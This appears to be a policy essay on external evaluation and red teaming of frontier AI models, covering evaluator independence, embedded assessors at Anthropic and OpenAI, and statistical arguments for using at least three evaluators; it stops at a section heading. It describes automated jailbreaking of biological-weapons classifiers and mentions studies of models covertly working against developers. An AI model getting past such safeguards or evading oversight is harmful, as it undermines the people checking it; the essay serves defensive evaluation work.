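The forum divides third-party assessment into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. In confirmation, an outsider reviews the company's work by rerunning its tests, asking whether the questions measure weapon-making or only general microbiology, or checking whether the results support the claim. In robustness work, the outsider tests the claim with different methods, which can include attacks on the safeguards.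 In supplementation, a company that lacks a suitable biologist hires one to design tests.

Each function needs a different kind of independence. A biologist who supplements the company's team can take instructions from the company, but the company should not then present the work as an outside check. Evaluators doing robustness work need control over its scope and method. Confirmation depends most on access, because an evaluator who sees only the tests the company chose to share cannot know what it left out. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. OpenAI writes that these tests "supplement" its own evaluations, but they are robustness work in the forum's terms.

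Organisations disagree about how much information external evaluators should see. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and protecting training data and model weights. "Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 framework with 47 co-authors, calls for much more access. It is the founding document of AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the framework defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits and argues that a credible audit depends on deep, secure access to non-public information.

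Limiting access to the "minimum necessary" is a problem because evaluators often learn what they need only after they start looking. If the developer decides what is necessary, it controls the investigation. The forum's worry about leaks is legitimate, but a secure room on the developer's premises would address much of it without limiting what evaluators can read there.

Lawmakers have begun to require outside checks, but not rounds of red teaming. MINT Research reports that, from 1 January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries.

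### Anthropic's automated red team

Outsiders have also had an advantage in numbers. A bug bounty can attract hundreds of people with different tricks, and no internal team is that large. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method that would do at least as well as all the participants in its own bounty combined. The targets were its classifiers, which are programs that try to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

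Anthropic declared the goal complete that October in *Previous goals* (2026). It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. For each of eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system's result was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

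The speed matters because builders who repair a filter on Monday could have it attacked again by Wednesday, so a two-week round would allow several repairs and retests. Few companies could run a bounty after every repair.

The result is weaker evidence that internal testing can replace outside evaluators. Anthropic built the system, ran the comparison and judged the outcome. The original goal included both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison covered only the biological classifiers. The 24 pairs also overlap, because they use the same eight questions against three generations of filters from the same company.

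Beating the best submission on each question also doesn't necessarily mean that the system beat the participants as a group. They may have found ten ways past a filter where the system found one excellent way, and builders need to know about all of them. Anthropic judged its own findings "more substantial in aggregate", which was the test it had set, but its short announcement doesn't give the number of distinct jailbreaks on each side or the computing cost. The company said it planned a more detailed post. An outside group could strengthen the result considerably by repeating the comparison with its own questions.

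An automated red team has no salary or career to lose, but it is still an internal evaluator because the developer chooses its questions, decides what counts as a success and controls who hears about the results. The automated red team in the comparison had the well-defined task of getting past a filter on a known question. The comparison did not test whether it would notice a harm that nobody had asked about.

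### Embedded evaluators and their funding

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but are based at the developer. In principle, they combine an employee's knowledge with an outsider's freedom. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring them into his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month, the White House presented a voluntary accord that encouraged companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledges and the accord did not settle who would pay the evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to.

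Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work, and said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent. The two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition, and although its evaluators may do honest work, a harsh report could put a much larger business relationship at risk.

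CNBC quotes Anthropic's view that funding for evaluators should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". With a pool, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would assign the evaluators, so no evaluator's income would depend on pleasing one company. Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposes that governments license evaluators. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, fears that evaluators who rely on the big developers for revenue will start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, but developers could still pick the most lenient licensed firm if they were allowed to choose, so it matters who assigns the evaluators as well as who pays them.

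METR told CNBC that it had accepted no payment from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk-assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but may publish without Anthropic's approval. Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

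That last condition is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rule that developers may not remove unfavourable findings, because a developer that can refuse permission altogether does not need to remove anything. Most outside evaluators in a red-team round do this narrow kind of work, so the lowest tier deserves as much attention as the top one.

Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He thinks six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the internal documents. Another difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's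 invitation.

In its public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) set a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a policy proposal on how governments can support deeper access for evaluators. The proposal is to cover evaluators' funding, the access they need and how to protect their independence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company and the researchers give conflicting accounts of why they were dismissed.

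Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes OpenAI's statement that an investigation found the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation.

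Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints, he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

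Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that other employees who work closely with outside groups could be fired next.

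The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not described the alleged breach in any detail, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private. Any company might have dismissed the researchers if they leaked secrets, but if they did not, OpenAI punished them for helping an evaluator it had invited.

Either way, the case shows why protection from retaliation has to cover an evaluator's contacts as well as the evaluator. Balesni said publicly that former colleagues were afraid to speak. An evaluator with access to every document can still miss a flaw if the engineer who knows about it doesn't want to be seen talking to them. A written rule on what staff may share would help, because without one cautious employees will share less than the company permits. A right to appeal to someone outside research management when the company alleges a breach would also help.

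### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI announced its embedded programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and includes protocols on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data.

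Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. METR may set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its work is therefore closer to supplementing OpenAI's research than to checking it independently, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likens it to contract work.

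Apollo Research has published its terms in some detail, which allows a comparison with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Information | Internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, which OpenAI may withhold for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
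| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others only after telling OpenAI |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research also agreed that it would publish something learned in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of a public report, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over whether Apollo Research can publish things that only employees know, such as whether anyone raised an alarm and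 was ignored.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI replied to NPR that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

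Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House accord, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. His verdict is fair, because someone who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no access to company chat would not feel much like an employee. Still, the assessors will see records that an outside red team working through an API would not, and Apollo Research can list the questions it was unable to answer.

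### Can an employee be independent?

If even invited outsiders struggle to get free of the developer, the case against employees may seem obvious. The argument runs as follows.

1. An evaluator is independent of the developer only if those who want the release control neither the evaluator's job nor their pay.
2. The developer controls the job and pay of every employee.
3. The developer wants the release.
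4. Therefore no employee can be independent of the developer.

The first premise is close to a definition, and Apollo Research similarly excludes the developer's employees from independent red teaming. The argument is weakest where its second and third premises treat the developer as one person. For example, the head of the product wants the release this month, while a board member who would have to answer for a disaster may prefer to wait. If the board member, and not the head of the product, controls the evaluator's job and pay, the conclusion no longer follows.

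Other industries have organised internal audit this way for decades. In many banks and listed companies, the chief auditor is an employee but reports to a committee of the board, which must approve the auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal. The auditor can examine any department and take findings to the committee without the chief executive's permission.

The accounting fraud at the telecommunications company WorldCom shows why that route matters. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, and her team uncovered billions of dollars in false entries that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. Cooper reported to the chief financial officer, who was involved in the fraud and asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the board's audit committee instead, which let her act on the findings without his support.

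An AI company could copy much of this by having the red team's leader report to a board committee, letting that committee set the team's pay, and giving every evaluator a written right to take findings to the committee. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that sufficiently independent internal assessors can carry out open-ended assessments, but it does not say what would make them sufficiently independent.

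The comparison with internal audit has limits. Internal auditors have professional standards and a long record of what a proper audit involves, and AI red teams have little of either. Banks also have outside auditors and government examiners checking them, in addition to internal audit. And sometimes everyone in a company wants the same outcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the offering could be the biggest ever. In the weeks before such a sale, board members and employees with shares at any company have reasons to hope for a quiet launch.

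The argument also rules out more evaluators than its supporters may want. Its first premise excludes Accenture, which Anthropic pays. If control over access counts too, METR is also excluded. Almost no evaluator can pass this test, so it doesn't help in choosing among them, and it is better to ask which parts of independence each one has. A well-protected staff team can be independent of both the builders and the product side, though not of the company.

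## Why at least three evaluators

An evaluator who answers to the board instead of the head of the product can still overlook a serious flaw. A second evaluator may catch it, and a third may catch something both others missed. A company could keep adding evaluators for as long as it could afford them, so a rule that sets the minimum at three needs a reason.

### The origin of the number

The minimum of three evaluators does not appear to come from any law, framework or standard. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI comes fairly close. Companies that sign it promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The passage uses the plural but does not specify how many evaluators are needed.

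The code even lets a company use no outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. The company may also go without them if it searches early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code's definition of an independent evaluator covers financial, operational and management dependence on the company, so two evaluators could meet it and still work in the same office, use the same method and miss the same problems.

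According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, applies to one evaluation at a time. A single organisation can therefore meet it, as SecureBio aims to do in every assessment. In September 2026 the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter, which has more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed "multiple evaluation organizations across a range of priority risk areas". Two organisations would count as multiple, and if each took a different area, no area would have more than one organisation.

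Developers' own frameworks don't seem to be the source either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them and sorts their contents into nine elements, such as capability thresholds and accountability, but a minimum number of evaluators is not among them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so they are unlikely to have specified how many evaluators should do this.

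There are three arguments for the design rule of using at least three evaluators. More evaluators find more flaws. The overlap between their findings helps estimate how many flaws nobody found. And when evaluators disagree, three can produce a majority.

### How many flaws three evaluators find

The best-known arithmetic on this comes from usability testing, in which researchers look for features of a product that confuse the people using it. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer, in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993), supposed that each evaluator has the same chance, *p*, of finding any given flaw. A flaw escapes only if every evaluator misses it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* evaluators. So the expected share of flaws they find is:

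share found = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Averaged over the projects they studied, *p* was 0.31, which gives these results:

| Evaluators | Share of flaws found | Gain from the last evaluator added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31 points |
| 2 | 52% | 21 points |
| 3 | 67% | 15 points |
| 4 | 77% | 10 points |
| 5 | 84% | 7 points |

Nielsen recommends three to five evaluators for usability inspections, in which specialists check a design against a list of principles. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (1990), by Nielsen and Rolf Molich, reports four experiments in which single evaluators found only 20% to 51% of the problems, while groups of three to five did rather well when their findings were pooled.

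The advice weighs the cost of another evaluator against the benefit of finding a few more confusing buttons. A company can fix a confusing button after customers complain, but if it misses a way to get the model's help with a pathogen, someone may cause serious harm before the company can fix it. An interface also has a limited number of screens, whereas people can type anything into a language model, so a *p* of 0.31 may be far too high for a red team. If *p* is 0.10, three evaluators find 27% of the flaws, and it takes 22 of them to find 90%.

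The curve also doesn't flatten suddenly at three evaluators. Each additional evaluator adds a little less than the one before, so where to stop depends on how much the company would pay for the next few points. The formula is a much better argument for having several evaluators than for any particular number.

More seriously, the formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose that half of a model's flaws are easy, with a *p* of 0.60, and half are hard, with a *p* of 0.02. The average is still 0.31, but three evaluators would find 94% of the easy flaws and 6% of the hard ones. That is about 50% overall instead of 67%, and slightly less than the formula predicts for two evaluators. Ten evaluators would find only 59%, and it would take 35 to have an even chance of finding a given hard flaw.

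The evaluators in this example never talk to each other, yet their misses coincide because the same flaws are hard for all of them. If every flaw had the average difficulty, two evaluators would both miss a given flaw with probability 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.48. With the two levels of difficulty, the probability is the average of 0.40² and 0.98², or about 0.56. The increase equals the variance in the chance of a miss across flaws, so the more flaws differ in difficulty, the less each extra evaluator contributes. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985) derived this result for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*.

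Choosing evaluators with different strengths can prevent this, but separate rooms and sealed reports can't. Suppose the flaws that are easy for a security engineer to find are hard for a linguist, and vice versa, with the same two probabilities. Every flaw is then easy for one of them, and together they find 1 − 0.40 × 0.98, or 61%. That is more than the three similar evaluators find, and more than the 52% the formula gives for two. In *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller made the general point about software that deliberately different methods can do better than independence would predict. A company that has already hired two network specialists may therefore gain more by replacing one of them with a different kind of specialist than by hiring a third.

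### Estimating what everyone missed

Like planted flaws, capture-recapture can estimate how much a round missed, but it needs only the evaluators' real findings. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that evaluator A finds 12 flaws, evaluator B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found half of A's flaws. If B finds half of all flaws, then B's 10 are half of the total, which must be about 20:

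12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have seen 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flaws, so about four remain.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, which is a good reason to keep reports sealed. If B had seen some of A's notes and the lists shared nine flaws, the estimate would fall to about 13. A and B would already have found that many between them, so the committee would conclude that almost none were left.

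Hard flaws also make the estimate too low. Take a model with 100 flaws, half easy and half hard, with the probabilities used above. On average, each evaluator finds 31 flaws, and 18 flaws are on both lists. The estimate is 31 × 31 / 18, or about 53. The two evaluators have found 44 flaws between them, so the committee would expect nine more, but 56 remain.

Nobody can detect this problem from two lists. Each flaw was found by both evaluators, only by A, only by B, or by neither. The committee can count only the first three groups. It needs all three counts to estimate the total number of flaws and the two evaluators' detection rates, which leaves none to check whether the evaluators were independent.

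A third evaluator, C, provides a partial check. Suppose the three find 20 different flaws: each evaluator alone finds four, each pair finds two that the third misses, and all three find two. C finds ten of these flaws, including four that A and B both miss. For each of the ten, the committee can see whether only A, only B, both or neither found it.

| | A and B both found | Only A found | Only B found | A and B both missed |
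|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the ten flaws C found | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Among the flaws C missed | 2 | 4 | 4 | Unknown |

The odds ratio measures how strongly A's and B's results are associated. It would be 1 if the evaluators were independent, but in the top row it is (2 × 4) / (2 × 2) = 2. A and B therefore tended to find the same flaws, although ten are too few to be sure. If the ratio is also 2 in the bottom row, then 2 × unknown / (4 × 4) = 2, so the unknown number is 16 and the estimated total is 36.

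The last step assumes that the link between A and B is the same whether or not C found the flaw, which statisticians call "no three-way interaction". Three evaluators can't test this assumption, because the estimate uses all seven visible counts. A flaw so obscure that nobody would think to look for it may well break the assumption.

The estimate is also very sensitive to how flaws are matched. If one flaw on both A's and B's lists turns out to be two different flaws with similar descriptions, a few counts change by one, and the estimate of unseen flaws jumps from 16 to 50. Red teamers will often face this question, since it isn't obvious whether a role-play trick in French and the same trick in Portuguese are one flaw or two. The company should settle its matching rule before anyone opens the reports.

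A more cautious method gives a lower bound. Anne Chao introduced it in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (1987). It is based on the idea that if evaluators keep finding flaws that nobody else found, there are probably many more. For three evaluators, the bound is:

unseen flaws ≥ (flaws found once)² / (3 × flaws found twice)

In the example, 12 flaws are on one list and 6 are on two. The lower bound on missed flaws is 144 / 18 = 8, so the total is at least about 28. The method allows some flaws to be harder to find than others, but it assumes that the three evaluators work separately and are equally likely to find any given flaw. It is also steadier than the odds-ratio estimate. If a flaw on two lists is counted as two separate flaws, the bound rises from 8 to 13.

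Although a high bound is a reason to keep testing, a low one is weak evidence that few flaws remain. For the model with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, three evaluators would on average produce a bound of about 5 while missing 50 flaws.

Software engineers have tried these methods on real inspections, in which several people read the same document or code and list its defects. Lionel Briand, Khaled El Emam and colleagues compared the available models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000). They found that accuracy depended strongly on the number of inspectors. With too few, no model was accurate enough and the estimates could be much too low. They advised against using the models with fewer than four inspectors. El Emam and Oliver Laitenberger were more optimistic about two inspectors in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with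 Two Inspectors* (2001), but they relied on simulated inspections.

This evidence favours four evaluators over three. A third evaluator makes it possible to notice that the other two's findings overlap suspiciously, but doesn't make the estimate of missed flaws accurate. Red teams also have fewer flaws to count than most software inspectors do. If three evaluators find four serious flaws in the area that matters most, a committee should read the reports of those four flaws instead of using a formula to estimate how many were missed.

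### Settling disagreements

The third argument is about how evaluators judge whether a finding is serious enough to hold the release. Suppose each evaluator dismisses a serious flaw 20% of the time and raises a false alarm over a harmless one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The group's error rates then depend on how many evaluators must agree to hold the release.

| Who must call the finding serious | Serious flaw gets through | Harmless finding holds the release |
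|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, working alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two | 4% | 19% |
| Both of two | 36% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If any one of the three can block deployment, a serious flaw gets through only when all three dismiss it, with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Under majority rule, it gets through when all three or exactly two dismiss it, with probability 0.008 + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104.

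Two evaluators can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A majority vote of three reduces both kinds of error compared with a single evaluator, and three is the smallest number that can do this. Of the three arguments, this is the only one that supports three evaluators specifically.

The company still has to choose between majority rule and letting any one evaluator block. Suppose that 10 of 100 disputed findings are truly serious. Majority rule lets about one serious flaw through and raises about three false alarms. If any one evaluator can block, almost no serious flaw gets through, but there are 24 false alarms. The stricter rule is worthwhile if missing a serious flaw does more than about 23 times as much harm as a false alarm. Help with making a pathogen easily exceeds that threshold, while an offensive joke probably doesn't.

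These figures also assume that the evaluators make mistakes independently. Suppose that each evaluator still dismisses 20% of serious flaws, but half of those are flaws whose danger none of the three understands. No voting rule can catch those shared mistakes, so even if any one evaluator can block, serious flaws get through 10.1% of the time instead of 0.8%.

Voting is also the wrong way to decide whether a flaw exists. In the capture-recapture example, 12 of the 20 flaws were on only one list. A majority vote would discard those 12, which are the main benefit of hiring more than one evaluator. If one evaluator finds a prompt that gets working attack code out of the model, the others can run the same prompt, and if it works, the flaw is real even though only one person thought of it. A company should therefore pool all the findings and remove the ones that can't be reproduced, allowing for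 attacks that work only some of the time.

Severity is harder to settle by running a prompt. If the model gives someone a laboratory protocol with two errors in it, one biologist may think a novice would get stuck, while another expects the novice to find the errors in a day. Several opinions are better than one in such cases. In *AutoRed* (2025), a paper on generating attack prompts automatically, three experts independently judged 200 entries from each of two data sets, and a majority vote settled each label. The researchers then checked whether an automatic scorer agreed with these labels. The experts rated material and did not search for flaws, so the study is a precedent for using three raters but not three red teamers.

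A committee should also know how far the raters agreed before the vote. The *Code of Practice* mentions reporting agreement between annotators as one way to avoid bias in labelling. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading when most findings are minor, because raters who call nearly everything minor will agree most of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

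Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose three evaluators rate 20 findings as serious or minor. They all say "minor" for 14 and "serious" for 2, and they split two to one on the other 4, with the majority saying "serious" for 2 of them. Any two evaluators agree on 87% of the findings on average. Since 20% of all the ratings are "serious", chance alone would produce agreement of 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.68) / 0.32, or only about 0.58, because much of the 87% agreement could have arisen by chance.

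Low agreement often means that the severity scale is vague, so the company can rewrite it and ask everyone to rate the findings again. If the evaluators still disagree, the report should include how they split. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of employees. A committee needs to know if one of three evaluators thinks a model can help make a weapon, and it can't learn this from a report that gives only "not serious, by majority".

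### What counts as one evaluator

These calculations go wrong if the company counts colleagues who share notes as separate evaluators. Three people who share notes may find more flaws than three who work alone, because one person's half-working trick can give another an idea. But the overlap between their findings can't be used to estimate how many flaws remain, and a unanimous vote may be one person's opinion that the other two adopted.

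Three firms that rely on the same attack software also provide little more coverage than one evaluator. If the software tries only English prompts, all three will miss a flaw that appears only in Thai, even if they are financially independent. The same applies to firms that rerun the developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) treats such reruns as a way to confirm the developer's claims. They can expose scoring mistakes, but they won't reveal a risk that the tests leave out.

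Joint testing by governments can have more participants than searches. In 2025 an international network of AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, including its main testing and analysis. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran the models. In all three of the network's published exercises, the leading institutes also ran the models.

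The paper separates the authority to set the framework, including what counts as harm and which automatic scorers to use, from the authority to contribute tasks within it. Kenya's tasks may well have exposed flaws that nobody else would have looked for. But an institute working within someone else's framework inherits any mistakes in the definition of harm or the scoring, so its agreement with the lead institute is weak evidence that either is right.

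Automation makes it easy to add evaluators that aren't independent. Three copies of one model will produce different attacks because their outputs are partly random, but they have the same training and will mostly miss the same problems. Running three copies is more like giving one evaluator three times as long than like using three independent evaluators.

Three different models are better, though they are more alike than their brand names suggest. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models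 had highly correlated errors even when they had neither in common. Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as they improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

Both studies mostly concern models answering questions, and an attacker with many attempts may be less predictable. Still, a company that uses three leading models as its evaluators should assume that they overlap until it has shown otherwise.

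People working separately can also make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. In the experiment, students at two universities worked from the same specification, without cooperating, to write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

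Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and 23 of the 27 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, far more than if their failures had been independent, and eight programs failed together on two tests. In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, they found that some programmers had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same inputs. They thought small changes, such as using different programming languages, would not help much.

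The students were writing programs, not looking for flaws, so the size of the effect may not carry over to red teaming. Its cause probably does, because evaluators in a round share a brief, just as the students shared a specification and found the same parts of it difficult. If the brief describes the attacker as a lone criminal who writes in English, three evaluators in three countries may all neglect other attackers. One remedy is to give one evaluator only the model and a list of the harms that matter, without the company's ideas about how an attack might work.

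Three specialists who each cover a different risk have the opposite problem. Even if they work independently, their lists cannot overlap, and none of them is qualified to dispute another's severity rating. Embedded evaluation tends to work like this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three evaluators, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with several other organisations in early discussions. SecureBio specialises in biology, so there may be as few as one evaluator for biological risks. OpenAI's four assessors, whom Mowshowitz considers good choices, each have a different assignment.

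A company that wants the benefits of three evaluators should therefore have three for each major threat. To count as separate, evaluators should have different staff, choose their own methods, use mostly different tools and submit their reports before seeing the others'. One organisation can cover several threats if it has the experts, so five threats don't require 15 contracts. If the company can't find three qualified evaluators for a threat, it should publish the number it has.

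Developers can plant known flaws in a model to check whether additional evaluators find more of them. If each of three evaluators finds six of ten planted flaws and their misses are independent, all three should miss about 6% of the flaws, or fewer than one of the ten on average. If all three miss the same four, the second and third evaluators found nothing that the first had missed.

### More evaluators, or one strong team

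Using more than three evaluators is most worthwhile when flaws are hard to find and people differ a lot in what they notice. If each evaluator has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw, three together have a 14% chance and ten have a 40% chance. More evaluators can also cover more languages and professions, and four is the minimum that Briand and colleagues recommended for capture-recapture.

More evaluators also mean more contracts, more duplicate reports and more people who could leak an unreleased model. If any one evaluator can block the release, false alarms become more common. At the 10% rate used above, at least one of ten evaluators would object to a given harmless finding 65% of the time.

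The opposite proposal is to spend the whole budget on one excellent team. Suppose a company has 300 hours for testing. If every hour of work has the same small chance of exposing a flaw, the total chance of missing it is the same whether one evaluator works for 300 hours or three work for 100 each. Dividing the hours helps if the evaluators think differently, but hurts if an evaluator's later hours are more likely to expose a flaw than the early ones.

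Later hours in an evaluation are often worth more than earlier ones. A team may need weeks to build the software for a realistic network attack. If that takes 150 hours, three evaluators working separately for 100 hours each won't finish it. The *Code of Practice* describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Three independent evaluators would need 60 days in total, so a company that can pay for only 30 could give each of them just 10.

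Access can also matter more than the number of evaluators. In Anthropic's exercise on a model with a hidden aim, the only team that failed had just API access, and adding two more teams with the same access might not have helped. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

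Depth also matters for statistical reasons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a test's value as evidence depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones, not on how many attacks succeed. Three independent evaluators who each have a 2% chance of finding a rare flaw will all miss it 94% of the time, so a clean report from them is almost as likely with the flaw as without it. One team with a 50% chance of finding it gives the committee much better evidence.

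One team is still a single point of failure. If its leader misunderstands the threat, nobody else is likely to notice. The team has no outside list of findings to compare with its own, and the company would have to trust the team's severity ratings or find others to check them after the search.

For a threat that could stop the release, it makes sense to first give one team enough time and access to test for it properly, and then add evaluators who work differently. With 300 hours, the main team might get 200, and two evaluators with other backgrounds might get 50 each and start without seeing the main team's work. This uneven split meets the rule of three but is poorly suited to capture-recapture. However, if someone with 50 hours finds a serious flaw that the main team missed in 200, the company learns that the main team's method has a gap and can send that team back to look for related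 flaws.

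## How findings feed the release decision

A red-team finding affects a release only when someone with the power to delay the release acts on it. Several steps lie between the evaluator's report and that decision, and a company can lose or understate the finding at any of them.

### One finding, from report to decision

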